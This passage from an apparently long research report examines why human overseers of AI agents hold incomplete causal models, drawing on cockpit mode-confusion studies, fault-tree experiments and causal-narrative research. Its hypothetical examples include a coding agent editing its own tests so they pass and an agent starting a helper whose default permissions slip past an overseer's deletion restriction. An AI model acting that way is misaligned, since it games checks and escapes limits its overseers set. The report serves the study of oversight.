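1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ᴺ

Suppose each variable independently has a one-in-five chance of mattering, and the overseer has a 90% chance of recognising each one that does. The chance that the overseer misses at least one variable that matters is then 18% with 10 variables, 64% with 50 and 87% with 100. People are also less likely to track a variable whose effect is noisy, because they learn little from each observation.

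Long experience may not help, because an overseer can attribute failures to something they record. In the example from the start of the report, an agent's code was wrong for 45% of vague requests and 17% of clear ones. Suppose an old and a new version of this agent both have these error rates, but 20% of the old version's requests are vague, compared with 60% of the new version's. An overseer who records the version but not the vagueness will find wrong code on 23% of the old version's tasks and 34% of the new version's. Seeing more tasks will make them more certain that the new version is worse.

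The small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives this a little support. Programming skill seemed to help people fix silent faults, but experience with agents didn't. Skill may have helped because the planted faults were ordinary programming mistakes that programmers already know to look for.

The attention theory doesn't fully explain where neglect comes from, because it starts from people's beliefs about what is likely to matter. But researchers can look for neglect without working out an overseer's whole graph. Hanna and colleagues predict that people's lasting mistakes will concern things they can't describe when asked. An overseer who can say how many tests failed last week, but not how many requests were vague or how many tests the agent edited, is probably neglecting vagueness and edited tests.

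A version of the seaweed experiment could separate the two theories. Researchers could give overseers complete logs of an agent's work, and later a table of its failure rates on vague and clear requests. Under either theory, the logs should change little. After seeing the table, overseers who had merely failed to notice vagueness should start taking it into account, while those with a fixed graph that leaves it out should keep blaming the new version.

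## How safety engineering predicts what operators overlook

Airline pilots, like overseers of AI systems, rely on a simplified picture of an automated system, and safety engineers can formalise that picture without causal graphs. They describe the automated system as a state machine, which lists the states it can be in and the rules by which events move it from one state to another, and they describe the operator's beliefs as a second state machine. A computer can then search for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

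The engineers developed this method to find mode confusion, which occurs when an operator is wrong about what mode a system is in. They work mainly on cockpits, so any application of their results to AI oversight here is an inference.

### A climb that didn't stop

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) takes an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when it was cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet as the target, which armed an altitude limit, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

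Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly at the target. The switch also disarmed the limit, since the levelling-off mode had replaced it. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet a minute. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with the limit disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. The only sign of this vulnerability was that the letters ALT had vanished from a small window on the display.

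Rushby supposes that a pilot might reasonably believe that the climb setting determines how the aircraft climbs and the limit determines whether it stops climbing. The pilot might also reasonably believe that the limit, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot cancels it. These beliefs leave out the levelling-off mode, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because operators don't need to know every internal detail of a machine.

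To find out whether the omission matters, Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether the limit is armed. A third variable records whether the pilot thinks the limit is in force. The two pictures agree as long as

pilot thinks the limit is in force = (limit is armed OR levelling-off mode is on)

A program called Murφ then tries every possible order of the pilot's actions and the aircraft's movements. It took about a quarter of a second to find this sequence:

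| Event | Autopilot's mode | Limit armed? | Pilot thinks the limit is in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The two pictures still agree in the third row, because the aircraft will stop at the target as the pilot expects, but they disagree in the fourth.

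Leveson and Palmer had found the same problem by hand and proposed keeping the limit armed until the autopilot starts to hold an altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new surprise, which the manual analysis hadn't reported. A pilot who paused the climb by selecting altitude hold would now disarm the limit without meaning to. Rushby corrected this, and the program found a third surprise, in which the aircraft would continue levelling off even if the pilot cancelled the limit partway through. After one more change, the search found no disagreement.

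Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any moment. When the repaired design had a light showing whether the limit was armed, and the pilot looked at it before every action, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise.

The engineers Degani and Heymann give more general criteria for an adequate operator model. The model must never show the machine in a mode it isn't in. It must include every mode change that the operator can trigger, and none that the machine won't make. The model can be much simpler than the machine and still meet all three conditions. Spiegler's result about harmless wrong graphs similarly separates details that a person can safely ignore from those they need.

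Engineers have since searched larger systems. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) examined the specification of a system with a human driver and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's internal state.

The results of such a search can be no more accurate than the two descriptions it compares. Rushby did not know whether the example matched the real autopilot, and the method leaves out attention and memory, apart from simple lapses like the forgetful pilot's. It also requires a finite description of the machine. Nobody can write one for everything a language model might do, but someone could write one for the software around it, such as its permissions and the tools it can use.

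### The operator in a control loop

Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, calls the operator's picture a process model. In this account, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses its process model to choose each command, and the feedback should keep the model up to date. Accidents can happen when the model no longer matches the process. The controller may then give a harmful command, leave out a necessary one, or give the right one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.

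Raising the climb rate would have been harmless if the captain had done it two tenths of a second earlier. The captain's process model was accurate until the autopilot changed mode, and the feedback about the change was too faint to correct the model.

Leveson has also compiled a list, with about 15 entries when Rushby wrote, of design features that tend to cause such errors. One is the indirect mode change, a mode change that the operator didn't command. Leveson and Palmer found the autopilot's fault by looking for indirect mode changes in its specification. Searching this way lets analysts predict what operators will overlook without knowing any particular operator's beliefs.

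The same fault could arise with an AI agent. Suppose an overseer tells a coding agent to ask permission before it deletes any file. Partway through the task, the agent starts a helper agent that runs with default permissions, which allow deletion. The overseer thinks the restriction holds until they lift it, as the captain thought about the altitude limit. A search would find the sequence "restrict, start helper, delete". An analyst using Leveson's approach would examine the moment the helper starts, because the permissions in force change then without a command from the overseer, and would check whether any feedback reports the change.

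### Why rarely needed conditions disappear

Rushby takes the operator's model from training materials or from experts' suggestions. The method therefore has the same limitation as the fixed-graph theory, because somebody has to supply the wrong model before anyone can work out its consequences. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tries to predict the wrong model itself. Sarter and Woods had found that even proficient pilots had clear gaps in their understanding of cockpit automation.

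Javaux studied four modes of a Boeing 737's autopilot and wrote out the 44 rules by which they switch on and off. For example, the rule for holding the current altitude is

button pressed AND autopilot not following the glide slope → altitude hold

The glide slope is a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The altitude hold button works only when the aircraft is not following this beam. Pilots use the button several times on a normal flight, but almost never while following the beam. Javaux argues that because this condition is nearly always met, pilots forget it and remember only that pressing the button holds the altitude. If air traffic control asks for level flight during the final approach, the pilot may press the button repeatedly without result.

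Javaux distinguishes how often a rule comes into play from how often each of its conditions is met on those occasions. If a condition is nearly always met, people forget it. If a rule rarely comes into play, they remember the whole rule poorly and may fill it in from similar rules they know better.

When a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, the autopilot levels off at the target altitude only if the target is more than 1,000 feet above the point where the climb began and a control surface on the tail is in a suitable position. Pilots seldom abandon a landing, and when they do, both conditions usually hold. Several other climbing modes level off without requiring these conditions. For both reasons, a pilot may assume that this mode doesn't require them either and not check that the aircraft has levelled off.

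Practice can produce the same kind of gap. Pilots usually rehearse aborted take-offs at high speed, when pulling back the thrust levers also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays connected and moves the levers forward again if the pilot lets go.

The evidence for this account is promising but weak. Javaux reports that it explains most if not all of the difficulties that instructors described or other researchers had published. It also predicted some difficulties nobody had mentioned, which instructors at the airline Sabena then confirmed. But Javaux knew of many of the difficulties before proposing the explanation, and the frequencies came from interviews with instructors, a method Javaux calls inaccurate. Javaux planned questionnaires and simulator experiments to test the account properly, and later published *A method for predicting errors when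 interacting with finite state systems* (2002).

If the account holds for overseers, it predicts which failure mechanisms they will neglect. A reviewer might start with the rule "if the tests pass, the code is correct, provided the agent left the tests alone". If the agent edits its tests on one task in 200, a reviewer who checks ten tasks a day would meet an exception about once in 20 working days, even if they noticed every one. We should expect the reviewer to gradually forget the condition, leaving "if the tests pass, the code is correct". Dhanorkar and colleagues found this rule of thumb among developers, though their interviews don't show how the developers came to believe it.

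Researchers could test this prediction without first guessing any overseer's causal graph. They could use an agent's logs to rank conditions by how often they hold, then ask overseers to state the rules they use. Overseers should leave out the conditions that almost always hold, no matter how much damage follows when those conditions fail. An explanation based on selective attention predicts different omissions, because what people attend to depends on what they already think is relevant.

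Javaux's account can also be combined with causal graphs. Forgetting the glide-slope condition amounts to deleting the arrow from the glide slope to altitude hold. Suppose one press in 200 happens on the glide slope. A pilot who fits the remaining graph to experience will think the button fails at random one time in 200, so pressing it again after a failure makes sense. The fixed-graph theory would therefore predict the repeated pressing that Javaux describes. Rushby suggests a similar combination for state machines, in which analysts would start from the training manual, remove what people are likely to forget, and run the search on what is left.

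### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Overseers may also base their understanding of a system on a diagram or checklist that someone else prepared. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 using fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results.

The researchers showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing.

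Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the correct figure by adding up the shares that people with the full tree had given to the missing branches and to "other". They also ran part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave |
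|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

People reassigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. The first group of students, whose tree lacked half of the main branches, attributed 43% of starting failures to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that cars were less likely to fail to start.

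Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In their data, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

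People may have had good reasons for some of these answers. Someone who trusts whoever drew the diagram could assume that it includes the most important causes, and so sensibly assign little to "other". The categories are also ambiguous, since a loose wire between the battery and the starter could belong to either branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations and a third, that people underestimate causes that don't come easily to mind. They varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately had people list causes and sort them into categories. They found that ease of recall was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity could make them worse.

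The participants in the fault-tree experiments had no records of real starting failures. This may explain why they differed from the overseer in the strict-tests example, who left out test gaming but still expected the correct total rate of harm. People without data seem to overlook a cause and also underestimate the total. The fault-tree experiments are probably the better guide for an overseer of a new AI system, because such a system has little history to fit. An oversight display with an incomplete list of failure mechanisms could lead overseers to make the same two errors.

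Slovic and colleagues also list causes that experts themselves tend to leave out of such trees. One is a single event that disables several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, because the designers hadn't separated the electrical cables that controlled them. An expert who overlooks such an event leaves a shared cause out of the causal graph, as the overseer with two AI reviewers did. Experts also fail to anticipate how people will respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees, for example, make floods rarer but encourage people to build on flood plains, so the average yearly loss can rise.

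### Loops and time

A causal graph can't contain a loop, but oversight contains many. For example, incidents lead to more checks, which lead to fewer incidents. State machines can represent loops because a machine can return to an earlier state. They also keep track of modes and the order of events. Rushby's search doesn't represent elapsed time, so it shows that the captain's mistake is possible but not how long the danger lasts. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines this kind of search with a simulation that represents time.

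However, the state machines in these examples contain no probabilities. A search can show that an agent might edit its tests and then pass them, but it can't show that a pass means a 92% chance of correct code. It also can't calculate what someone will wrongly infer from a record of past tasks.

The usual way to represent a loop in a causal graph is to unroll it over time, giving each variable a separate copy for every step. Suppose that an organisation checks an AI system's work only in weeks that follow an incident, and that a check cuts the chance of an incident that week from 30% to 10%. The loop then becomes a chain:

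incident in week 1 → check in week 2 → incident in week 2 → check in week 3

More generally, if Sₜ is the state of the system at step t and Eₜ is what happens to it, then

P(S₀, …, S_T | E₁, …, E_T) = P(S₀) × P(S₁ | S₀, E₁) × … × P(S_T | S_{T−1}, E_T)

If every probability after the first is 0 or 1, the formula describes an ordinary state machine. The autopilot fits the formula, and the captain's error is a missing arrow in the causal graph, from "nearing the target" at one step to "limit disarmed" at the next.

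Unrolling therefore closes much of the gap, but the result depends on the length of the time steps. In the example, incidents happen in a quarter of all weeks. Someone with weekly records will find the true effect of a check, with incidents in 10% of weeks with a check and 30% of weeks without. Someone whose records show only whether each two-week period had a check and an incident will find incidents in 67% of periods with a check and 30% of those without. This is because many of the checks came after an incident in the same period, and the records don't show which came first. An unrolled graph of the captain's climb with one-second steps could lose the order in the same way, because the two mode changes were only a tenth of a second apart.

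Unrolled graphs are also unwieldy. Rushby's final version of the autopilot and pilot has seven reachable states, whereas a graph of its three variables over 100 steps has 300 nodes. The arrows don't show under what conditions an effect occurs. Changing the climb rate removes the altitude stop only while the autopilot is levelling off, but the graph has an arrow for this effect at every step. The condition is in the probabilities attached to the arrow, which the fixed-graph theory assumes people learn correctly. A pilot who has almost never changed the climb rate during those few seconds has had little chance to learn those probabilities.

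Spiegler's condition for when a wrong causal graph is harmless doesn't apply to overseers either, because it covers only people who act before seeing any other variable. Overseers alternate between watching and intervening, so most of their actions respond to something they have already seen.

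## Do people reason as if they held a causal graph?

Spiegler's formula and Rushby's search both assume that a person applies a single causal graph to every question. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that people might instead weigh several models at once, or might remember only which pairs of variables go together and combine those pairs when asked a question. In either case, there may be no fixed graph for researchers to find.

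An overseer who reasoned from a single causal graph would give consistent answers. If they thought that vague requests cause wrong code only through misreadings, they would also think that vagueness does not cause wrong code once the agent has understood the request. An overseer who worked out each answer separately might believe the first claim and deny the second, so we could not reliably predict one answer from the other.

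### Opposite stories about the same data

Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested Spiegler's formula with data in which the subject's action has no effect. One dataset had 16 equally likely rows, each showing a choice (blue or green), a symbol (a triangle or something else) and a result (on or off):

| | Triangle, on | No triangle, on | No triangle, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0 | 4 |
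| Green | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The result is on in half the blue rows and half the green rows. The true graph is choice → symbol ← result, as in the Dieter's Dilemma.

Subjects decided how often to play blue. They earned a dollar if the result was on, minus a cost that grew as they moved away from an even split. The best policy was to play blue 50% of the time, and playing only one colour would cost them a third of their expected earnings.

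Some subjects then read a chain narrative with advice to choose blue more often, because triangles appear only with blue and the result is always on when there is a triangle. Others read a collider narrative with advice to choose green more often, to counteract the fact that blue always fails when there is no triangle. Both narratives describe real patterns in the table.

Someone who believes the chain thinks that blue produces a triangle half the time. The result is on in every row with a triangle and in a third of the others, so for blue they expect

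0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33% = 67%

and for green 33%. Someone who believes the collider thinks that blue works only when a triangle happens to appear, which is 25% of the time. They expect green to work between 38% and 63% of the time, since no row combines green with a triangle. Spiegler's formula therefore predicts that people will play blue 75% of the time after the chain narrative and between 22% and 41% after the collider narrative.

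About 1,500 people took part online and 103 in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. In both groups, the narratives moved choices in opposite directions, as predicted. Online subjects played blue 18 percentage points more often after the chain narrative than after the collider narrative, which is about a third to a half of the 34 to 53 points the formula predicts.

The chain narrative also influenced subjects' choices when it was harmful. In another dataset, green succeeded twice as often as blue, but many subjects who read the chain narrative still played blue more than half the time.

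### The story or the instruction

Ambuehl and colleagues object that every narrative told subjects what to choose. Telling people to choose blue more often, with no explanation, had a similar effect, so subjects may have followed the advice and ignored the causal story.

Charles and Kendall answer with a dataset in which the choice, the symbol and the result are all unrelated. The chain narrative then describes a pattern that doesn't exist, so it should sway only people who are inattentive or eager to please. It moved 47% of online subjects and 27% of laboratory subjects in its direction. With the original dataset, the remaining subjects responded to the narratives much as the full sample did. Across all online subjects, the chain narrative led to 7 points more blue when the data contained the pattern than when they didn't.

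This answers only part of the objection. Before reading anything, subjects played blue 57% of the time with the original dataset and 53% with the one without correlations. That gap accounts for 4 of the 7 points and leaves roughly 3 for the story itself. Charles and Kendall attribute the gap to many subjects having found the chain in the data on their own. This would also explain why subjects who were simply told to choose blue did so 5 points more often when the data contained the correlations.

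### The graphs people build for themselves

Only a quarter of online subjects began with a policy close to 50%. Half leaned toward blue and a quarter toward green. To find out why, Charles and Kendall asked 201 other people to study the data and write advice for future subjects, with a payment if their advice won an auction and readers found it helpful. The advice fell into these groups:

| Advice | Original data | Data without correlations |
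|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37% | 48% |
| Chain narrative | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Collider narrative | 2% | 0% |
| Choose more blue, with no causal story | 11.5% | 18% |
| Choose more green, with no causal story | 8.5% | 5% |
| Too vague to use | 25.5% | 27% |

About half of the usable advice on the original data recommended an action because of an effect that doesn't exist. About 15% of the writers described something close to the chain. They usually followed their own advice and were more certain, on average, than writers who gave correct advice. When 401 new subjects read the winning entries, the chain narratives by these writers influenced them about as much as the researchers' chain narratives had influenced other subjects.

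Chain narratives nearly disappeared when the data contained no correlations, which suggests that people build them from correlations. But about a third of the usable advice on that data still favoured one colour, so some of these errors evidently don't come from fitting a wrong graph to real correlations.

The advice is some evidence about which wrong graph people will choose, a question the fixed-graph theory leaves open. People may find chains easier to think of than colliders because they can check a chain two variables at a time, but have to consider a collider's three variables together. When asked for real-world examples of both, people rated colliders as harder to think of. If overseers are similar, they are more likely to believe that suppression works through an agent's written reasoning, as in the earlier example, than to wrongly believe in a collider. Still, most of the people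 who wrote advice didn't describe a chain.

### Weight on several models

When Charles and Kendall showed people two competing narratives and asked how likely each was to be true, 92% of the responses gave some weight to both. People's choices fell between the policies the two narratives imply, and the more weight they put on the chain, the more blue they played. This is a problem for Spiegler's theory and for Eliaz and Spiegler's, which both assume that a person relies on one graph at a time.

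These people didn't reason like careful statisticians comparing several hypotheses either. In 40% of cases, the probabilities they gave the two narratives added up to more than 100%. A careful statistician would have used the table to reject both the chain and the collider.

People also gave weight to both sides on familiar subjects. Charles and Kendall asked 200 Republicans and Democrats about ten topics, such as whether arming citizens puts guns in criminals' hands or protects people against armed criminals. Participants gave weight to both accounts in 94% of cases. This evidence is weaker because the question was how often each account applies, and someone could sensibly think each is right some of the time.

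We can still calculate the beliefs of someone who averages several graphs. In the suppression example, an overseer who gave equal weight to the true graph and the graph with the reversed arrow would believe that suppression reduces shortcuts by 9 points instead of 18. But we would need to know the weights, which are free parameters that the fixed-graph theory avoids.

People may use fewer models when they have more work to do. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) in which either of two known models might determine an outcome. When subjects had to calculate each model's prediction themselves, they used only the more likely model, although they acknowledged that the other might be right. A busy overseer might act on one graph while admitting, if asked, that it could be wrong.

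### Whether people's beliefs fit together

A stricter test is to ask people about every causal effect in a small system and see whether any graph could produce all their answers. Ambuehl and colleagues report an unpublished experiment of this kind by Ambuehl and Huang (2025). Subjects spent 100 rounds with three yes-or-no variables and then predicted what would happen if someone set each variable from outside.

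In the version based on the Dieter's Dilemma, the action A has no effect on the outcome Y. Ambuehl and Huang proved that the chain A → X → Y is the only graph that can lead a person to think it does. Anyone who holds this graph must also think that A makes no difference to Y once X is fixed. For example, a dieter who thinks the supplement works by changing a blood chemical should expect no benefit from it if a doctor holds the chemical constant. Subjects' answers violated this prediction.

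Perhaps they were averaging several graphs. If so, a person's list of beliefs B should be a weighted average of the beliefs that each graph D implies when fitted to the data:

B = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

The weights q are zero or more and add up to 1. Even with many graphs, some sets of beliefs match no weighted average, as the suppression example shows. The overseer chooses when to suppress mentions, so we can rule out graphs in which something else causes suppression. Suppose we ask how suppression would affect shortcuts if something else prevented every mention anyway. Depending on the graph, the earlier record implies either no effect or a 20-point increase, the latter because unmentioned shortcuts occurred only with suppression on. No average of these answers is a decrease, so an overseer who thinks suppression would reduce shortcuts even then holds beliefs that no mixture of graphs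 can explain.

Ambuehl and Huang's data also rejected mixtures, but subjects' beliefs were about three times closer to the best mixture than random answers would have been. Causal graphs therefore capture something about how people think. Random answers are a low standard, though, and people who had only noticed which variables tend to occur together would probably also come closer than that.

Ambuehl and Huang also changed the system to see whether people would take the action more or less often, as Spiegler's personal equilibrium predicts. People's behavior shifted in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. One reason may be that people underestimate effects in general. Many subjects perceived effects only a quarter as large as those in their data.

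### A larger trial

In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a larger online trial with 1,080 people, due to run from 28 May to 1 September 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December.

Their *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”* includes a direct test of whether people fit a chain. Some subjects will face a system like the dieter's, in which the action does nothing. Others will face a system in which the chain is true and the probabilities match those that someone in the first group would infer by fitting a chain. If people fit chains, the two groups should behave alike.

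Subjects will also do tasks with only an action and an outcome. These measure how much people underrate an effect when there is no middle variable to misplace. The researchers can use this measurement to predict behaviour in the three-variable systems, which should help distinguish a general tendency to underrate effects from underrating caused by a wrong graph.

Another part of the trial is closer to oversight. Subjects see a signal, choose whether to act, and then learn the outcome. The signal helps predict the outcome, but the action doesn't affect it. An overseer is in the same position if they see an alert, decide whether to restart an agent, and then learn whether the task failed, provided that restarting can't change the result. Spiegler's result about harmless wrong graphs doesn't apply here, so this part could be the most informative about overseers.

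### Evidence from psychology

Some results from psychology suggest that people reason as if they held a causal graph. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) described an action either as the start of a chain, where it affects a middle variable, which affects a third variable, or as one of two effects of the middle variable, which is then a common cause. These graphs are Markov equivalent. When subjects only learned that someone had taken the action, they drew the same conclusions about the middle variable from both graphs. When the person chose the action deliberately or was forced to take it, subjects judged the middle variable more likely in the chain than in the common-cause graph, as the do() rule requires.

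People are less reliable at judging what a middle variable blocks. Rehder (2014), as described by Ambuehl and colleagues, asked subjects to assume a causal chain and told them the value of its middle variable. The subjects still thought the final effect was more likely when the first cause was present. Psychologists call this a failure of screening off, and Ambuehl and Huang found the same kind of error.

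Park and Sloman (2013) suggest that people may be adding a hidden variable. In one of their examples, strong sunlight leads people in Africa to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. In another version, they wear the sleeves to protect against malaria. Across several such examples, learning that one effect was absent lowered subjects' estimate of how likely the other was from 76 to 67 when both effects had the same mechanism, but only from 75 to 72 when the mechanisms differed. Subjects in the sunglasses example may have reasoned that someone without long sleeves was probably somewhere less sunny. If so, they do have a causal graph, but with more variables than the researchers' graph. However, if researchers can add hidden variables after the fact, their theory can explain almost any answer.

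People do better when judging a graph somebody else has drawn, as many of Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects did. They also screen off correctly more often when the system contains no randomness.

When people explain away, their judgments generally move in the right direction but not far enough. In Morris and Larrick (1995), people who read an essay supporting Fidel Castro became less sure that its author supported him when they learned that the author had been assigned a side at random. In the earlier example, correct code and edited tests were two causes of passing tests, and learning of an edit should have lowered the probability of correct code from 92% to 70%. An overseer who explains away too weakly would leave it above 70%, even with the right graph.

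### Neglect that depends on the question

The most relevant result for overseers is that people seem to consider alternative causes when they reason from an effect back to its cause, but often neglect them when they predict an effect from a cause (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman 2010, 2011).

Return to the agent that misreads 10% of clear requests and 50% of vague ones. Its code is wrong 80% of the time after a misreading and 10% of the time otherwise. An overseer who thinks only about misreadings when making a forecast will get these figures:

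| | True rate of wrong code | Forecast from misreadings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests | 17% | 8% |
| Vague requests | 45% | 40% |

These overseers will expect clear requests to produce less than half as much wrong code as they actually do. They will also think that vagueness makes wrong code five times as likely, when the true figure is less than three times. But if someone shows them wrong code from a clear request and asks what happened, they may readily name causes other than vagueness, which account for 53% of such cases.

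This overseer considers the other causes in only one of the two tasks, so no single graph describes both answers. If overseers behave this way, interviewing them about past incidents will overstate how much they understand when they decide what to check next.

People may not notice such gaps. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. Ambuehl and colleagues note that people rely on coarse causal pictures that leave out much of the mechanism, and often don't realise how much is missing. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that their graph is complete.

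People can also see effects where there are none, even in a simple table. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, as did 16 of 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, but the average person concludes that the medicine works. In a similar scenario, Ng and colleagues (2026) found that participants spontaneously assumed the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illnesses. The fixed-graph theory assumes that people who compare an action directly with its outcome will estimate its effect correctly. These results suggest that even this comparison might not correct the mistaken beliefs of the dieter, or of an overseer with a complete record.

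People also add causal arrows that don't belong, whereas the overseer in the hint example left one out. Fernbach and Sloman (2009) found that people often learn causal links one at a time. If changing X is followed by changes in Y and Z, they tend to conclude that X affects both directly, although X may affect Z only through Y. Spiegler's theory deals with errors from missing arrows and treats extra arrows as harmless.

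### Asking people for their graph

To predict an overseer's errors, researchers need a reliable way to find out which graph the overseer holds. They can ask the overseer for numbers, words or a drawing. Ambuehl and colleagues explain the strengths and weaknesses of each method.

Researchers can ask people numerical questions about how likely an outcome would be if someone set a variable to a certain value. This method doesn't require assuming that people think in graphs, but the number of questions quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. The questions can also draw people's attention to causes they would otherwise have ignored, which is a serious flaw when studying which causes people neglect.

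Drawings are quick to make and look like the graphs in the theory, but people may not realise how much they claim by leaving out an arrow. Ambuehl and Huang (2025) collected both drawings and numerical answers from the same subjects. The numerical answers predicted subjects' choices well, while the drawings predicted neither their choices nor their numerical answers.

Verbal accounts are the most natural, but researchers have to turn them into graphs. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, asked people in an open question what had caused the rise in inflation, and two research assistants separately coded each answer as a graph. Their agreement depended on how much of the graph had to match:

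| What had to match | Chance that the second coder agreed |
|---|---|
| A single arrow | 77% |
| The whole graph | 51% |
| The whole graph, when the first coder's had an indirect effect | 21% |

Indirect effects matter most for the theory's predictions. In the hint example, routing the effect through the system's reasoning shrank it from 60 points to 9. If two people who read the same interview usually disagree about a graph with indirect effects, they will also disagree about what the theory predicts. Verbal accounts are more useful for finding out which variables an overseer considers, which may be enough to identify a cause the overseer never mentions.

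Ellis and Thysen's method infers a person's causal graph from their choices, without asking them about it. It assumes that people fit their graph to the data without error, but the evidence that people underrate effects suggests that they don't.

### Direction and size

Charles and Kendall recommend that economists keep using Spiegler's formula because it predicts the direction of people's errors well, even though their data reject its exact figures in most cases. But the size of an error can matter as much as its direction when an overseer is deciding whether to act. Suppose that suppressing mentions of shortcuts does 0.10 units of damage per task. The fitted chain implies a benefit of between 0.16 and 0.20 units, so the theory predicts that the overseer will suppress mentions on every task. An overseer who perceived only a quarter of that benefit would never suppress them, so the theory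 would correctly predict that they believe in a benefit but mispredict what they do on every task.

Underrating also makes a missing arrow harder to detect. An overseer with the correct graph who recognised only a quarter of the hint's effect would estimate it at 15 points, while the chain, which lacks the direct arrow, implies 9. If an overseer estimated 12 points, a researcher couldn't tell whether the overseer had left out the direct arrow or underrated it.

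The researcher could learn more by changing how common hints are. An overseer who reasons from the chain will infer a smaller effect as hints become more common, even if they underrate every effect by the same proportion, while one who reasons from the correct graph should give the same estimate. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how an overseer's beliefs will change with the data than how strongly they will hold them.

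## What people who use AI systems get wrong

Most experiments on causal graphs use abstract systems, such as symbols and coloured counters. Other researchers have studied people judging real AI systems, and some of the mistakes they found look like missing or misplaced arrows in a causal graph. But few of these researchers set out to test causal graphs, so this reading of their results is usually an inference.

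### Guessing which sentence caused another

Someone who reads an AI model's written reasoning may form a picture of which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how accurate this picture is. They asked people which earlier sentence had influenced a later one in reasoning that the AI models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 produced while solving 15 grade-school maths problems.

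To find the real influences, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. The deleted sentence counted as a cause if the new version had a different meaning:

sₖ → sₜ if M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without sₖ) differ in meaning

Here M is the model, q is the maths problem, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences. The model always chose its most probable next word, so the two versions couldn't differ by chance. A second AI model rated how similar they were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

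Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target. Participants could also see how the target sentence would have begun without that cause. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A technical background, familiarity with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

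Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so something about Qwen-3's reasoning led them to the wrong sentences. But each figure is based on only about 25 questions, and the difference might not hold for other questions.

Of these experiments, the one by Levy and colleagues comes closest to testing a causal graph. They define both the model's process and the reader's picture of it as sets of causal links between sentences, and they found that people put the links in the wrong places. Because they asked about one link at a time and gave people no records to learn from, the experiment can't show whether people fit a wrong graph to data, as Spiegler's theory assumes.

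### What deleting a sentence measures

Deleting a sentence may also not find the cause that a reader has in mind. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step".

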